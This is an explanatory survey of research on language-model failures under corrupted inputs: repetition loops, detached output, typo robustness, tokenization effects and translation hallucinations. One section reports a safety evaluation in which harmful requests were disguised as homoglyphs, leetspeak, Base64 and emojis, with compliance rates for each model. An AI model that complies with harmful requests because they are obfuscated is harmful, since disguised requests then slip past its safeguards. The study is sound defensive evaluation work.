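# How language models fail when their inputs are heavily corrupted

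## What heavy perturbation is and how failures are described

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from its training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training as assistants. They handle ordinary mistakes well, and usually give the same answer to a question with a typo as to a clean one. If the damage goes far enough, the output breaks down, often in similar ways across different inputs. A *perturbation* is a change that someone makes to a model's input or internal values, such as adding typos or noise, or deleting words. A perturbation of the input is heavy when so little of the original request survives that even a patient human reader would struggle to recover it. *Out-of-distribution* input is any input unlike the model's training data, whether or not anyone damaged it.

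Several kinds of breakdown recur. In a *repetition loop*, the output repeats the same word, phrase or passage and does not stop by itself. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sent short strings of meaningless characters from many scripts to twelve models. One of them, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, first described its string as ciphered text, then repeated a single Korean syllable thousands of times, then printed lion emoji until it hit the length limit. *Stock output* is a fixed phrase that a model gives to many unrelated inputs. In the same experiments, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly considered whether a content policy applied to a garbled prompt and ended with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The refusal had some basis in the input, since the string contained a German word for sexual contacts. *Detached output* is fluent but has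 little or nothing to do with the input. Given another such string, Mistral-7B-Instruct invented a conversation about the history of the United States and wrote both sides of it.

*Garbled text* has broken or invented words, or incoherent grammar. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) had a small Llama model narrate Joseph Conrad's sea novella *Typhoon* endlessly, with its earlier output fed back as input. One passage begins "MacWhirr clingeth tao wreckage loshnin ship fraazecalm".

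Whether some of these outputs count as failures depends on the input. A short message asking the user to clarify is the right reply to a string that contains no request, and several of the models that Eshra and colleagues tested eventually produced one. The same message would be a failure if the input were a question with three typos.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, including its own output. A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats. Generation ends when the rule picks a special end-of-text token or when the output reaches a limit set by the operator. So a model that never gives the end token a high enough probability will run to the limit, whatever it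 is writing.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At temperature $T=1$, two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those probabilities. At $T=0.5$ they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at $T=2$ about 0.67 and 0.33. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first token of a correct fact has a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding always takes that token, while random sampling skips it about half the time. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the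 decoding rule, and two experiments on the same model can produce different failure rates only because they decode differently.

Developers train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, mostly with example instructions and feedback on its answers. Stock refusals and the tendency to stop generating come largely from post-training. Ivgi and colleagues found that base models usually keep generating until the token budget runs out, while instruction-tuned models more often output the end token.

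*Activations* are the internal numbers that a model computes between receiving the input and producing probabilities. Each layer of the model has one list of these numbers per token. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Wei and colleagues used, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each list. Researchers can read activations, for instance with a *probe*, a simple formula that they train to predict from those numbers whether a response is going wrong. They can also change activations by adding a chosen direction, which is called activation steering, or by adding random noise. Noise inside the model is a useful comparison for damaged prompts because it disturbs the computation without changing the text. If it produces the same loops and garble as scrambled letters do, then the explanation for these failures isn't specific to scrambled letters.

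### The ways an input can be hard

Damaged characters are only one source of difficulty, and it helps to keep five apart:

- Damaged characters: typos, swapped or deleted letters, random symbols. The request is still there under the noise, up to a point.
- An unfamiliar format: a rare encoding, odd delimiters, a strange layout. All the content survives, in a form that training data seldom contains.
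- Missing content: a maths problem without one of its numbers. What remains may be perfectly clean text.
- Extreme length or repetition: pages of padding, or one word many times over.
- A question beyond the model's knowledge: Ivgi and colleagues, for example, prompted models for 25 manga by an artist who does not exist.

The types of perturbation overlap in some cases. Deleting enough characters from a maths problem, for example, also removes its numbers, so the problem has missing content as well as damaged text.

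The best reason for the separation comes from *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), which found that a model's performance under one kind of perturbation is a rather poor guide to its performance under another. Golsefid made 4,473 altered versions of 100 grade-school maths problems, in seven families with five levels each, and tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on them. A model's *collapse point* is the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its own score on the clean problems. phi4-mini, a small open model, collapsed at level 2 under noisy spelling but did not collapse under added irrelevant sentences. gpt-4o-mini never collapsed under noisy spelling but collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences. The two stronger models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, did not collapse under either.

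The seventh family made the questions unanswerable, so the right response was to flag the problem. All four models did this well when a necessary number was missing (92% to 95% of cases), but much less well when the question included invented entities (33% to 67%). When the premise was impossible, three of the four flagged the problem in only 7% or 8% of cases, and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. These questions contained no misspellings, which shows that clean text can be harder for models than damaged text.

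Golsefid deliberately kept the noise mild by using automatic checks to discard any version that no longer implied the original problem. Eshra and colleagues went to the other extreme and used strings that contain no underlying request.

### Three tests for regular states

A *failure state* is a recognisable kind of bad output that recurs across many different inputs. The term implies that broken outputs fall into a small number of kinds. This could easily be false, because each damaged input might break a model in its own way. The claim can be checked with three tests.

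Failures form a small set of states only if a few categories cover nearly all of them. Ten categories that leave a third of the bad outputs unclassified would not meet this condition.

Another requirement is convergence, meaning that different perturbations must lead to the same categories of failure. If typos only ever caused misreadings and long inputs only ever caused loops, the categories would just rename the perturbations. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) left the input untouched and instead blocked the tokens that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have preferred at the beginnings of words. On 64 maths problems that the model otherwise solved, it mostly stopped making sense: it never reached a final answer, or it repeated a short fragment until the token budget ran out. Confident wrong answers were rarer. Loops therefore appear both after meaningless prompts and after interference with the output,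 as convergence predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and a reading of selected failures, and a shared loop category does not show that the other categories are shared. One proposed explanation for convergence is that a network with little usable information falls back on a *default output*, whatever the damage was.

The last is persistence. A model should be much more likely to be in state $S$ at the next step if it is in $S$ now than if it is not. Wei and colleagues measured something close to this. An automatic judge rated 82% of passages clean when they followed ten clean passages of a sea story, and 28% when they followed ten degenerate ones. The gap is large, but the measure lumps every kind of degeneration together, so it cannot show that a looping model keeps looping rather than, say, drifting to another story.

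Eshra and colleagues use a cruder measure, response length. In a sample of 200 meaningless prompts, 16% of the responses from a distilled DeepSeek model ran past 20,000 tokens. When the limit was raised to 100,000 tokens, 11.5% still reached it, so most responses that pass 20,000 tokens apparently continue to the higher limit. Some responses do recover. One from Nemotron consisted mostly of severe repetition for over 14,000 tokens and then gave a short, sensible answer.

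A definition of failure can easily build in persistence by accident. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, count a response as failing only if its repetitive pattern lasts until the 4,096-token limit. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to raise an alarm before the *onset* (the first token of the failure). But every loop they label a failure persists by definition, because loops that ended counted as healthy, so nobody can use such labels to estimate how often models recover.

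A rival view is that failures lie on a continuum, which the categories divide into ranges. Ivgi and colleagues found some support for this view. As a model wrote more, its text became gradually more repetitive, with no clear jump. This doesn't refute persistence, because a gradual change could still end in a state that is hard to leave, but it does make the boundary between two states partly a matter of choice.

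### Why a list of categories proves little

Coverage looks like the easiest of the three tests to pass, and researchers can pass it without learning much. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish observed failures, the categories researchers sort them into, and the underlying modes that nobody observes directly. The number of categories depends on how finely researchers divide the failures, so Arbuzov and colleagues treat it as a noisy proxy for the number of modes.

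They cite a count by Wen and colleagues in which two error types cover 86.35% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. One of the two is AssertionError, which Python reports when a program runs and returns a result that fails a test. The category is large because almost any wrong idea about a problem can lead to this error, so its size is almost no guide to how many different things went wrong.

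Sometimes the instructions for classifying failures determine what a study finds. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), the prompt that generates the categories limits how many there can be. The evaluation of corrupted output in *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has only two labels, unintelligible language and repetition loops, so it does not record stock refusals or fluent answers to the wrong question. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) gives each error exactly one of five labels, using a fixed order of priority when several apply. A response that both lacks the relevant knowledge and misreads the question always counts as a knowledge gap, which makes comprehension failures look rarer than they are.

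Whether a borderline response counts as a repetition loop depends on the scoring rule. Given a meaningless string, Qwen3.5-9B filled its 20,000-token budget by repeating one sentence with a different topic each time, checking whether it should mention that it could write about dragons, then phoenixes, then prayer, and so on through more than 370 subjects. Eshra and colleagues score repetition as $1 - D_2 D_3 D_4$, where $D_n$ is the number of distinct $n$-token sequences in the response divided by the total number of $n$-token sequences. A similar response scored 0.9899, just under their cutoff of 0.99, so it doesn't count as a loop under their rule, although a reader would probably call it one.

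An "other" category may miss failures that fit none of the listed types, because a human annotator or an automatic judge may well pick a listed type anyway. Survey researchers have long known that respondents tend to choose from the options they are given. A guide from the Pew Research Center, reproduced in *Pew Question And Survey Design Article 1 New York School Resources* (2025), describes a poll that asked American voters which issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out five issues, 8% of respondents named something else, compared with 43% when the question was open.

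Automatic judges can also be unreliable at assigning an "other" label. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had a Llama model sort news reports of political violence into twelve types, including "Other". They scored each type by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Other" scored lowest at 0.404, and the next lowest type scored 0.597. Leftover categories can come out too large or too small when the rules for using them are vague, so a small "other" class from a judge is weak evidence about whether the named classes cover the failures. Wei and colleagues sensibly gave their judge an "other" option with a space to describe the failure, alongside eight named classes, but they do not report how often the judge used it, which the coverage test requires.

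*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) used a better procedure to classify 705 problems reported by users of open models. People labelled the problems by hand, partly because automatic labelling might push new kinds of failure into generic categories. Two annotators drew up categories from a fifth of the reports, then checked them against further reports until no new categories appeared. Even so, the symptoms formed either four broad groups or 33 narrow ones, depending on the level of detail. A stronger check would be to develop the categories on failures from one perturbation, then have annotators apply them unchanged to failures from a very different one, without knowing which perturbation produced which output. If few cases then landed in "other", the fit would not be entirely a result of how the categories were drawn up.

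## Prompts with typos, scrambled characters and unusual encodings

Typos are probably the most common corruption in real prompts, and a few of them usually lower a model's accuracy by a few points. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates typing errors on keyboards for 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. A typo rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words. Zhao and colleagues added typos to the test questions but not to the surrounding instructions, and tested 18 open models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

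The table gives scores for one of them, the 4-billion-parameter assistant version of Google's Gemma 3, in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| General knowledge | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| School maths | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
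| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

Guessing would score about 33% on the first task and 25% on the next two, so the last general-knowledge figure is close to chance. Reading comprehension falls less, presumably because a passage often contains several clues to the same answer. Across whole model families, maths scores fell most. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were almost unaffected by 10% typos when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but with 70% typos their maths score fell from about 40 to about 27.

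Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of typo. At the 70% rate, the same Gemma model solved 38.8% of the maths problems with keyboard-like typos, 16.4% with edits from Wikipedia's revision history, and 12.0% with typos that ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because human-like typos already appear in the models' training data. Another possible reason is that their program never alters numbers, whether digits or words like "three", so every maths problem keeps its figures.

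Larger models are somewhat more robust to typos. At 10% typos, the smallest Gemma assistant lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Post-training raised scores on clean text but did not visibly improve robustness, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt. The effect of typos also depends on the language. At 10% typos, Gemma's average rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell by 10.6% of its clean value in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of training data and to familiarity with the Latin script. Gemma's score did not fall in Greek, however, which fits this explanation badly.

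Larger and newer models still lose accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted one character in each of 10% of the words in four sets of test questions. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, averaged 90.8% on the clean questions and 81.5% when characters were replaced with ones from neighbouring keys. With its reasoning mode on, its accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%, even though reasoning gives a model room to notice and correct a typo. Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" lengthened the prompts but barely changed the accuracy of the four small open models in the main experiments.

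The treatment of numbers may partly explain why these results are worse than those of Zhao and colleagues at a nominally equal corruption rate. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, a legible but wrong number. A model that computes the answer for 51 has read its prompt correctly, so some of the measured loss in accuracy isn't a reading failure.

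### How models read broken words

A typo changes a language model's input more than it changes the page for a human reader. A *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words, but it usually splits a misspelled word into several fragments that seldom occur together in training text. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested five tokenizers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* and found that changing one character altered about 3 tokens on average (2.7 to 3.7), while deleting an entire word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

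Large models cope well when words are split into unusual tokens, as long as all the letters are still there in the right order. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models clean GSM8K problems but made every character a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell much further, from 58.9% to 24.0%.

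Zhuo and colleagues also put an invisible character after every visible one, a method meant to deter exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. DeepSeek's reasoning model still solved 88.5% of the GSM8K problems, down from 94.4%, and it solved 70.6% with three invisible characters after each visible one. Qwen3-30B with reasoning fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three. Llama-3.1-70B fell to 10.0% with one, although splitting the text into single-character tokens had lowered its score by only about five points.

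Some models write out a cleaned-up version of a corrupted problem before solving it. Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode off, did this in 67% of its responses, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 5%. Qwen was right in about half of the responses with a rewrite and a third of those without, but this is only a correlation, since easy problems may be easier both to restore and to solve. Changing the prompt gave better evidence that rewriting helps. Asking Qwen to clean the text first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and an example of how to do it raised accuracy to 78.8%.

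Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model does most of the cleaning implicitly, as its layers process the input, and that this process becomes less reliable as the noisy text gets longer. The rewriting does not seem to follow a rule such as "skip every second character". A model using such a rule would copy the letters one at a time, but Qwen produced whole words, writing "the" as one token, even after an example that spelled out every letter separately. A rule would also work as well late in a long text as at the start. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, accuracy on clean text hardly changed, but accuracy on text with one invisible character after each visible one fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. They also found *attention heads*, components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones, that concentrate on the real characters and mostly ignore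 the noise, but they do not show that these heads do the cleaning.

Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K problems with typos and replaced parts of its computation with the corresponding parts from its run on the clean problem. Replacing only the attention pattern lowered accuracy further, by 41% of the accuracy gap between clean and damaged text. Replacing only the contents of the damaged tokens closed 56% of the gap, and replacing both closed 71%. A plausible interpretation is that correctly aimed attention does harm when the tokens it retrieves are still wrong. If so, a spell-checker in the prompt and an adjustment to attention would each fix at most half the problem.

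This evidence is suggestive and rests on 100 problems per condition. Restoring both parts clearly helped three of the four models, but the result for the fourth, a Qwen model, was too uncertain to interpret. The baseline also varied between experiments. At the same nominal noise rate, Llama-3.1-8B solved 51.8% of the GSM8K problems with keyboard typos in the main experiment, 64.2% in a second and 42% in a third.

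Many people can read words with their inner letters scrambled, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. English spelling makes such words easier to recover than they look, because this kind of scrambling rarely makes two words indistinguishable, as it does with "form" and "from". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) found that it does so for only 1,372 (0.12%) of the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. The share among everyday words is probably higher, because a vocabulary of that size includes many names and rare strings.

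They then hid each ambiguous word and had BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly in 96.58% of 2.55 million sentences. The rest of each sentence was clean, so the figure shows how much good context helps, but when all the words are scrambled, the context is damaged too.

### The shape of the decline

Averages over a few noise levels leave open whether performance falls steadily or suddenly. Tao and colleagues measured whole curves, mainly for *text-embedding models*, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use them to match queries with documents. In the main test, the model compares pairs of sentences, and its score is the rank correlation between its similarity values and human ratings. Tao and colleagues damaged up to half of the characters or words,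 at 13 levels, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = (1-c)\,e^{-(k\varepsilon)^{\beta}} + c.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of characters or words damaged, and $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the score at that level, so the left side is the share of the clean score that remains. The floor $c$ is the share that would remain under the heaviest noise. The rate $k$ controls how quickly the score declines, and the exponent $\beta$ controls the shape of the decline.

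With $\beta = 1$, the curve is an ordinary exponential, so each additional bit of damage removes the same fraction of what is left above the floor. Random character changes fit this well, with an estimated $\beta$ of 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.899 to 1.017). In this sense, character errors behave as if each one acts independently of the others.

For dropped words, the estimate of $\beta$ is 1.181, and the interval, 1.028 to 1.334, excludes 1. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is approximately $(1-c)(k\varepsilon)^{\beta}$, so doubling the number of dropped words multiplies the loss by $2^{1.181}$, or about 2.27. The formula therefore implies that the first few dropped words do slightly less than their share of the damage, although Tao and colleagues interpret the estimate to mean that they do more. With $c = 0$ and $k = 1.68$, the formula gives a surviving score of 89% when 10%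 of the words are missing, 76% at 20% and 64% at 30%. This agrees with the measurements, in which nine models kept 87% to 89% of their score with 10% of the words missing and 63% to 65% with 30% missing. Over this range the decline is nearly a straight line. Perhaps most sentences are still clear without a word or two, and the damage grows once a model can no longer infer the missing words from the rest.

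Character noise does far more damage at the same nominal rate. With 10% of the characters changed, the nine models kept only 51% to 63% of their score. Part of this gap comes from measuring the rate per character. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error ($1 - 0.9^5$). Rates from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. For example, a 10% typo rate in the work of Zhao and colleagues is much milder than 10% character noise here.

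The nine models' scores also vary more under character noise than under dropped words, where their curves almost coincide. The spread under character noise is roughly half as large among models that share a tokenizer. Tao and colleagues also used the same method to train four models, one that takes single characters as input and three that take ordinary tokens. With 10% of the characters changed, the character-based model kept 70% of its clean score and the others kept 49% to 55%. This is good evidence that tokenization is a large part of the problem, at least for small embedding models.

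Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted next-token probabilities in 18 chatbot-type and base language models. The measure runs from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. With 10% of the characters changed, it was 0.241 for Llama-2-7B and 0.362 for Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model was less stable by this measure, although large models generally lose less accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a model can change its next word considerably and still arrive at the right answer.

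A smooth accuracy curve can also result from abrupt failures on individual prompts. If the answers to 1,000 prompts each flip from right to wrong at a different noise level, average accuracy still declines gradually. A small arithmetic slip, a repetition loop and an answer to a different question each lower accuracy by the same amount. To find out whether damaged prompts produce a few recurring kinds of failure, researchers have to label the models' outputs.

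### Harmful requests in seven written forms

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on requests that a model ought to refuse. A language model wrote 300 requests in six areas, including cybercrime, harassment and disinformation. Maddula gave each model every request in seven forms, which produced 10,500 responses.

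One form is plain text, the baseline. Two others leave the words intact, one adding emojis and the other invisible characters. *Homoglyphs* are letters from another alphabet, here Cyrillic, that resemble Latin ones. *Leetspeak* replaces letters with digits of similar shape. The encoded form uses Base64, a standard way of representing data that makes a sentence look unreadable. The hybrid form combines several of these changes.

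Every response got one of four labels. *Harmful compliance* means the model understood the request and gave usable help. A *safe response* means the model understood the request but gave no usable help. *Comprehension failure* covers answers to a different task, harmless misreadings and claims that the text is illegible. *Indeterminate* responses are too empty or garbled to classify. The last column of the table shows how many of the 343 harmful baseline responses became comprehension failures when the same model received the same request in another form.

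| Written form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate | Harmful at baseline, now misread (of 343) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0.00% | – |
| Emojis | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.00% | 1 |
| Homoglyphs | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% | 51 |
| Hybrid | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% | 235 |
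| Leetspeak with emojis | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% | 242 |
| Encoded | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% | 299 |

Only 0.47% of all responses were indeterminate. Even on encoded prompts, where two thirds of responses missed the request, a judge could nearly always interpret what the models wrote.

The response was often a fluent answer to a question nobody had asked. Mistral AI's Mistral 7B would state that it had decoded the text and then perform an unrelated, harmless task. It answered a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, one about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for a paper airplane, and one about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B answered a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Translation systems also produce this kind of detached output from noisy input. Here it is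 more misleading than an obvious breakdown because the response claims that the decoding succeeded and contains no sign of an error.

Errors from misread fragments look different because they keep a visible trace of the input. One leetspeak prompt rendered "step-by-step" as two numbers with "by" between them. Mistral read the numbers as dimensions and interpreted the request as being about downloading a 573 by 573 pixel image.

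Homoglyphs made the models switch languages in some responses. Llama 3.1 8B wrote some Cyrillic text in response to 23 of its 300 homoglyph prompts, and Llama 3.2 3B sometimes began a refusal in Cyrillic and then returned to English. The original requests were all in English, so the look-alike letters apparently pushed the models towards a language that uses them. Maddula rightly does not treat the switch itself as a failure. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe, while an unrelated digression counts as a comprehension failure.

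The pooled rates hide large differences between models. The comprehension failure rate on encoded prompts was above 90% for Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, but only 27.00% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.33% for Gemma 2 9B. The lower rates may reflect refusals rather than an ability to decode Base64, because Maddula counts a short refusal as a safe response even if the model shows no sign of having understood the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B also failed more often on leetspeak (37.00%) than on encoded text, although leetspeak is easier for people to read. This may be because the model tends to give a stock refusal when it sees an encoded string.

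### Why comprehension needs its own score

Encoding the prompts reduced harmful compliance from 22.87% to 0.13%, but it also reduced the share of safe responses from 76.87% to 32.93%, since most of the encoded prompts produced no evidence that the model had understood and declined. Safety tests commonly measure only whether the model complied with a harmful request, so they would miss the second drop and make encoding look like an excellent safety measure.

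At baseline, 343 responses were harmful. When the same requests were encoded, 299 led to comprehension failures, 34 to safe responses, 10 to indeterminate outputs and none to harmful compliance. So at most a tenth of the apparent improvement came from models that recognised the request and refused it. In leetspeak, 67 of the 343 became safe and 26 stayed harmful.

The distinction matters because a developer who saw only a low compliance rate might conclude that encoded requests need no further safety training. The next version of the model might then decode them well and comply about as often as it does with plain-text requests. Comprehension failures also affect people who paste encoded text for innocent reasons. They might get a useless answer, such as a birthday party plan, and a compliance score for harmful requests would not record it.

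Counting only the requests that the models understood still overstates the gain in safety. Compliance across all models then falls from about 23% for plain text to 4% for leetspeak, but mostly because the mix of models changes. Mistral 7B complied with 91.00% of the plain requests, far more than any other model, but misread 84.33% of the leetspeak ones. It understood at most 47 leetspeak requests and complied with 25 of them, so it has little effect on the pooled leetspeak figure. Tests of this kind should therefore report all four outcomes for each model separately.

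The same caution applies to the 343 traced responses, because 273 of them (80%) came from Mistral. They mostly show how one very compliant model loses track of the request. Models can differ widely even when the prompt stays readable. Adding emojis raised Mistral's harmful compliance to 98.67% and cut Gemma 2 9B's from 12.00% to 0.33%. Neither model had any comprehension failures, so Gemma's drop looks like a real increase in refusals. The emojis may not be the cause, though, because that version also rephrased each request as a "How to" question.

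The largest gap in the design is that it has no harmless prompts in the same seven forms. Without them, nobody can tell whether the models have trouble reading encoded text in general or only when it contains a harmful request. If a model answered encoded geography questions correctly but still turned encoded ransomware requests into *Hamlet*, the explanation would have to involve its safety training. Zhuo and colleagues' maths results show that small models struggle with disguised text even when it is harmless, but that study used other models and a different disguise.

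The labels are also uncertain for leetspeak, encoded and hybrid prompts, where they matter most. An automatic judge that saw the original request assigned most of the labels, and a fixed rule labelled the short refusals. A human annotator agreed with 93 of the labels on 100 randomly chosen responses. But when the annotator checked 29 leetspeak, encoded and hybrid responses labelled as comprehension failures, only 19 were confirmed. Six looked like safe responses, two looked like harmful compliance and two were indeterminate. If that ratio held for all encoded prompts, their comprehension failure rate would be about 43% instead of 65.60%. A sample of 29 is too small to correct the number, but it suggests that the true rate is lower. The main conclusion would still hold after such a correction, because comprehension failures would still far outnumber new refusals among the 343.

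All five models are small, and at least four ran in compressed versions that store each parameter in about four bits, which may have made the prompts harder for them to read. Each prompt got one randomly sampled response. Maddula also asked three of the models to keep their responses to 75 words, and many responses from Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B broke off early. The low rate of indeterminate outputs is therefore weak evidence about repetition loops, which usually appear in longer responses.

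In an additional run, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, had comprehension failures on only 4.00% of leetspeak prompts, which is encouraging for larger models. But all 300 of its responses to encoded prompts were empty. Maddula reran 46 prompts from the affected part of the experiment without a length limit, including 22 that had produced nothing, and got a response to every one. The generation settings had caused the empty responses, so Maddula excluded the model from the main analysis.

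### Prompts with nothing to recover

The meaningless strings that Eshra and colleagues tested produce loops much more readily than encoded requests, which still have a meaning that a good enough reader can extract. To make the comparison fair, the study gave all ten open models strings from the same source, each made of 40 tokens chosen at random from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Qwen3-14B responded with more than 20,000 tokens to 0.4% of the strings, Mistral 7B to 9% and Qwen3.5-9B to 38.5%. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model trained to reason at length, did so for all 200 strings it received. The rates of extreme repetition were similar, at 0.6%, 7%, 44.5% and 100% in the same order.

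A model's failure rate on gibberish depends on where the strings come from. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of overlong responses rose from 1.8% to 30.5% when the strings came from its own vocabulary instead of Qwen's. Tokens that are rare in training can derail a model by themselves, and some sources of strings may contain more of them than others. Eshra and colleagues use their percentages to compare models on a fixed set of inputs, and say they are not estimates of failure rates in everyday use. Most responses were of ordinary length, with a median of about 330 tokens for GPT-OSS 20B on the Qwen-based strings.

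They also tested two commercial models from 2026, which give overlong responses so rarely that estimating the rate required a special sampling method. The method starts with 1,000 random strings and keeps the 100 that led to the longest responses. It then makes small changes to those strings to produce a new set of 1,000, all of which lead to responses at least as long as the shortest among the 100, and repeats the process. Each completed round multiplies the estimated rate by one tenth. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 33.5% of the strings after three rounds led to responses of 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimated rate for strings from the original source is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 0.03%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate is 1.3%.

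In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget and the model returned no visible text, which the four-label scheme would call indeterminate. With Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original random strings before length became an issue. A user would see no loop in either case. A test that counted every blocked prompt as a safe response would give Claude a high score, even though the random strings contained no requests to decline.

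## Translation and speech recognition systems given noise

Machine translation researchers described detached output and repetition loops years before chatbots were widely used. A neural translation system has an *encoder*, which turns the source sentence into activations, and a *decoder*, which writes the translation one token at a time from those activations and the tokens it has already written. The decoder is in effect a language model that has to follow a source. Translation researchers call output that has little or nothing to do with the source a *hallucination*, a word that for chatbots usually means a false statement.

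*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; usually cited as Lee et al.) showed that hallucinations were easy to trigger in many common kinds of translation system. The method makes a small change to a source sentence and checks whether the translation changes completely. Adding one token to the start of the sentence triggered hallucinations most reliably.

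Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a version of this method based on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. The original translation must score above 0.09 against a human translation, a threshold low enough that a fairly poor translation can pass. The translation of the altered sentence must score below 0.01 against the original translation, which means the two have almost nothing in common.

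A few typos can make a translation system produce text unrelated to its input. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) describe a system that translated an English sentence about Republicans Abroad well into Chinese. After they deleted five letters from the sentence, the system produced a notice that a website's administrators may keep or delete any comment. Starting from 50,000 sentences, they collected 1,307 hallucinations caused by an inserted token, 623 caused by misspellings and 270 caused by stray capital letters. Their detection rule only picks up translations that have lost nearly all resemblance to the original.

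In at least one translation system, the source still influenced the output when the decoder hallucinated, but the decoder no longer worked through the source as it translated. Xu and colleagues estimated how much each source token and each earlier output token contributed to the next token. The source contributed slightly more in hallucinated translations than in good ones. But its contribution came from a few tokens and stayed nearly the same from one step to the next, whereas in a normal translation it shifts as the decoder moves through the sentence.

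### Wrong pairs in the training data

Raunak and colleagues divided hallucinations on unaltered sentences into detached translations and *oscillatory* ones, which are repetition loops. One detached translation turned a German sentence about carrying out checks more rigorously into "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more in the same style. An oscillatory one turned a sentence about producing 30 million pizzas into a string of clauses saying the US "has been" in one thing after another.

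They then tried to produce each type on purpose by training small translation models on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs plus about 21,000 wrong pairs, arranged in different patterns.

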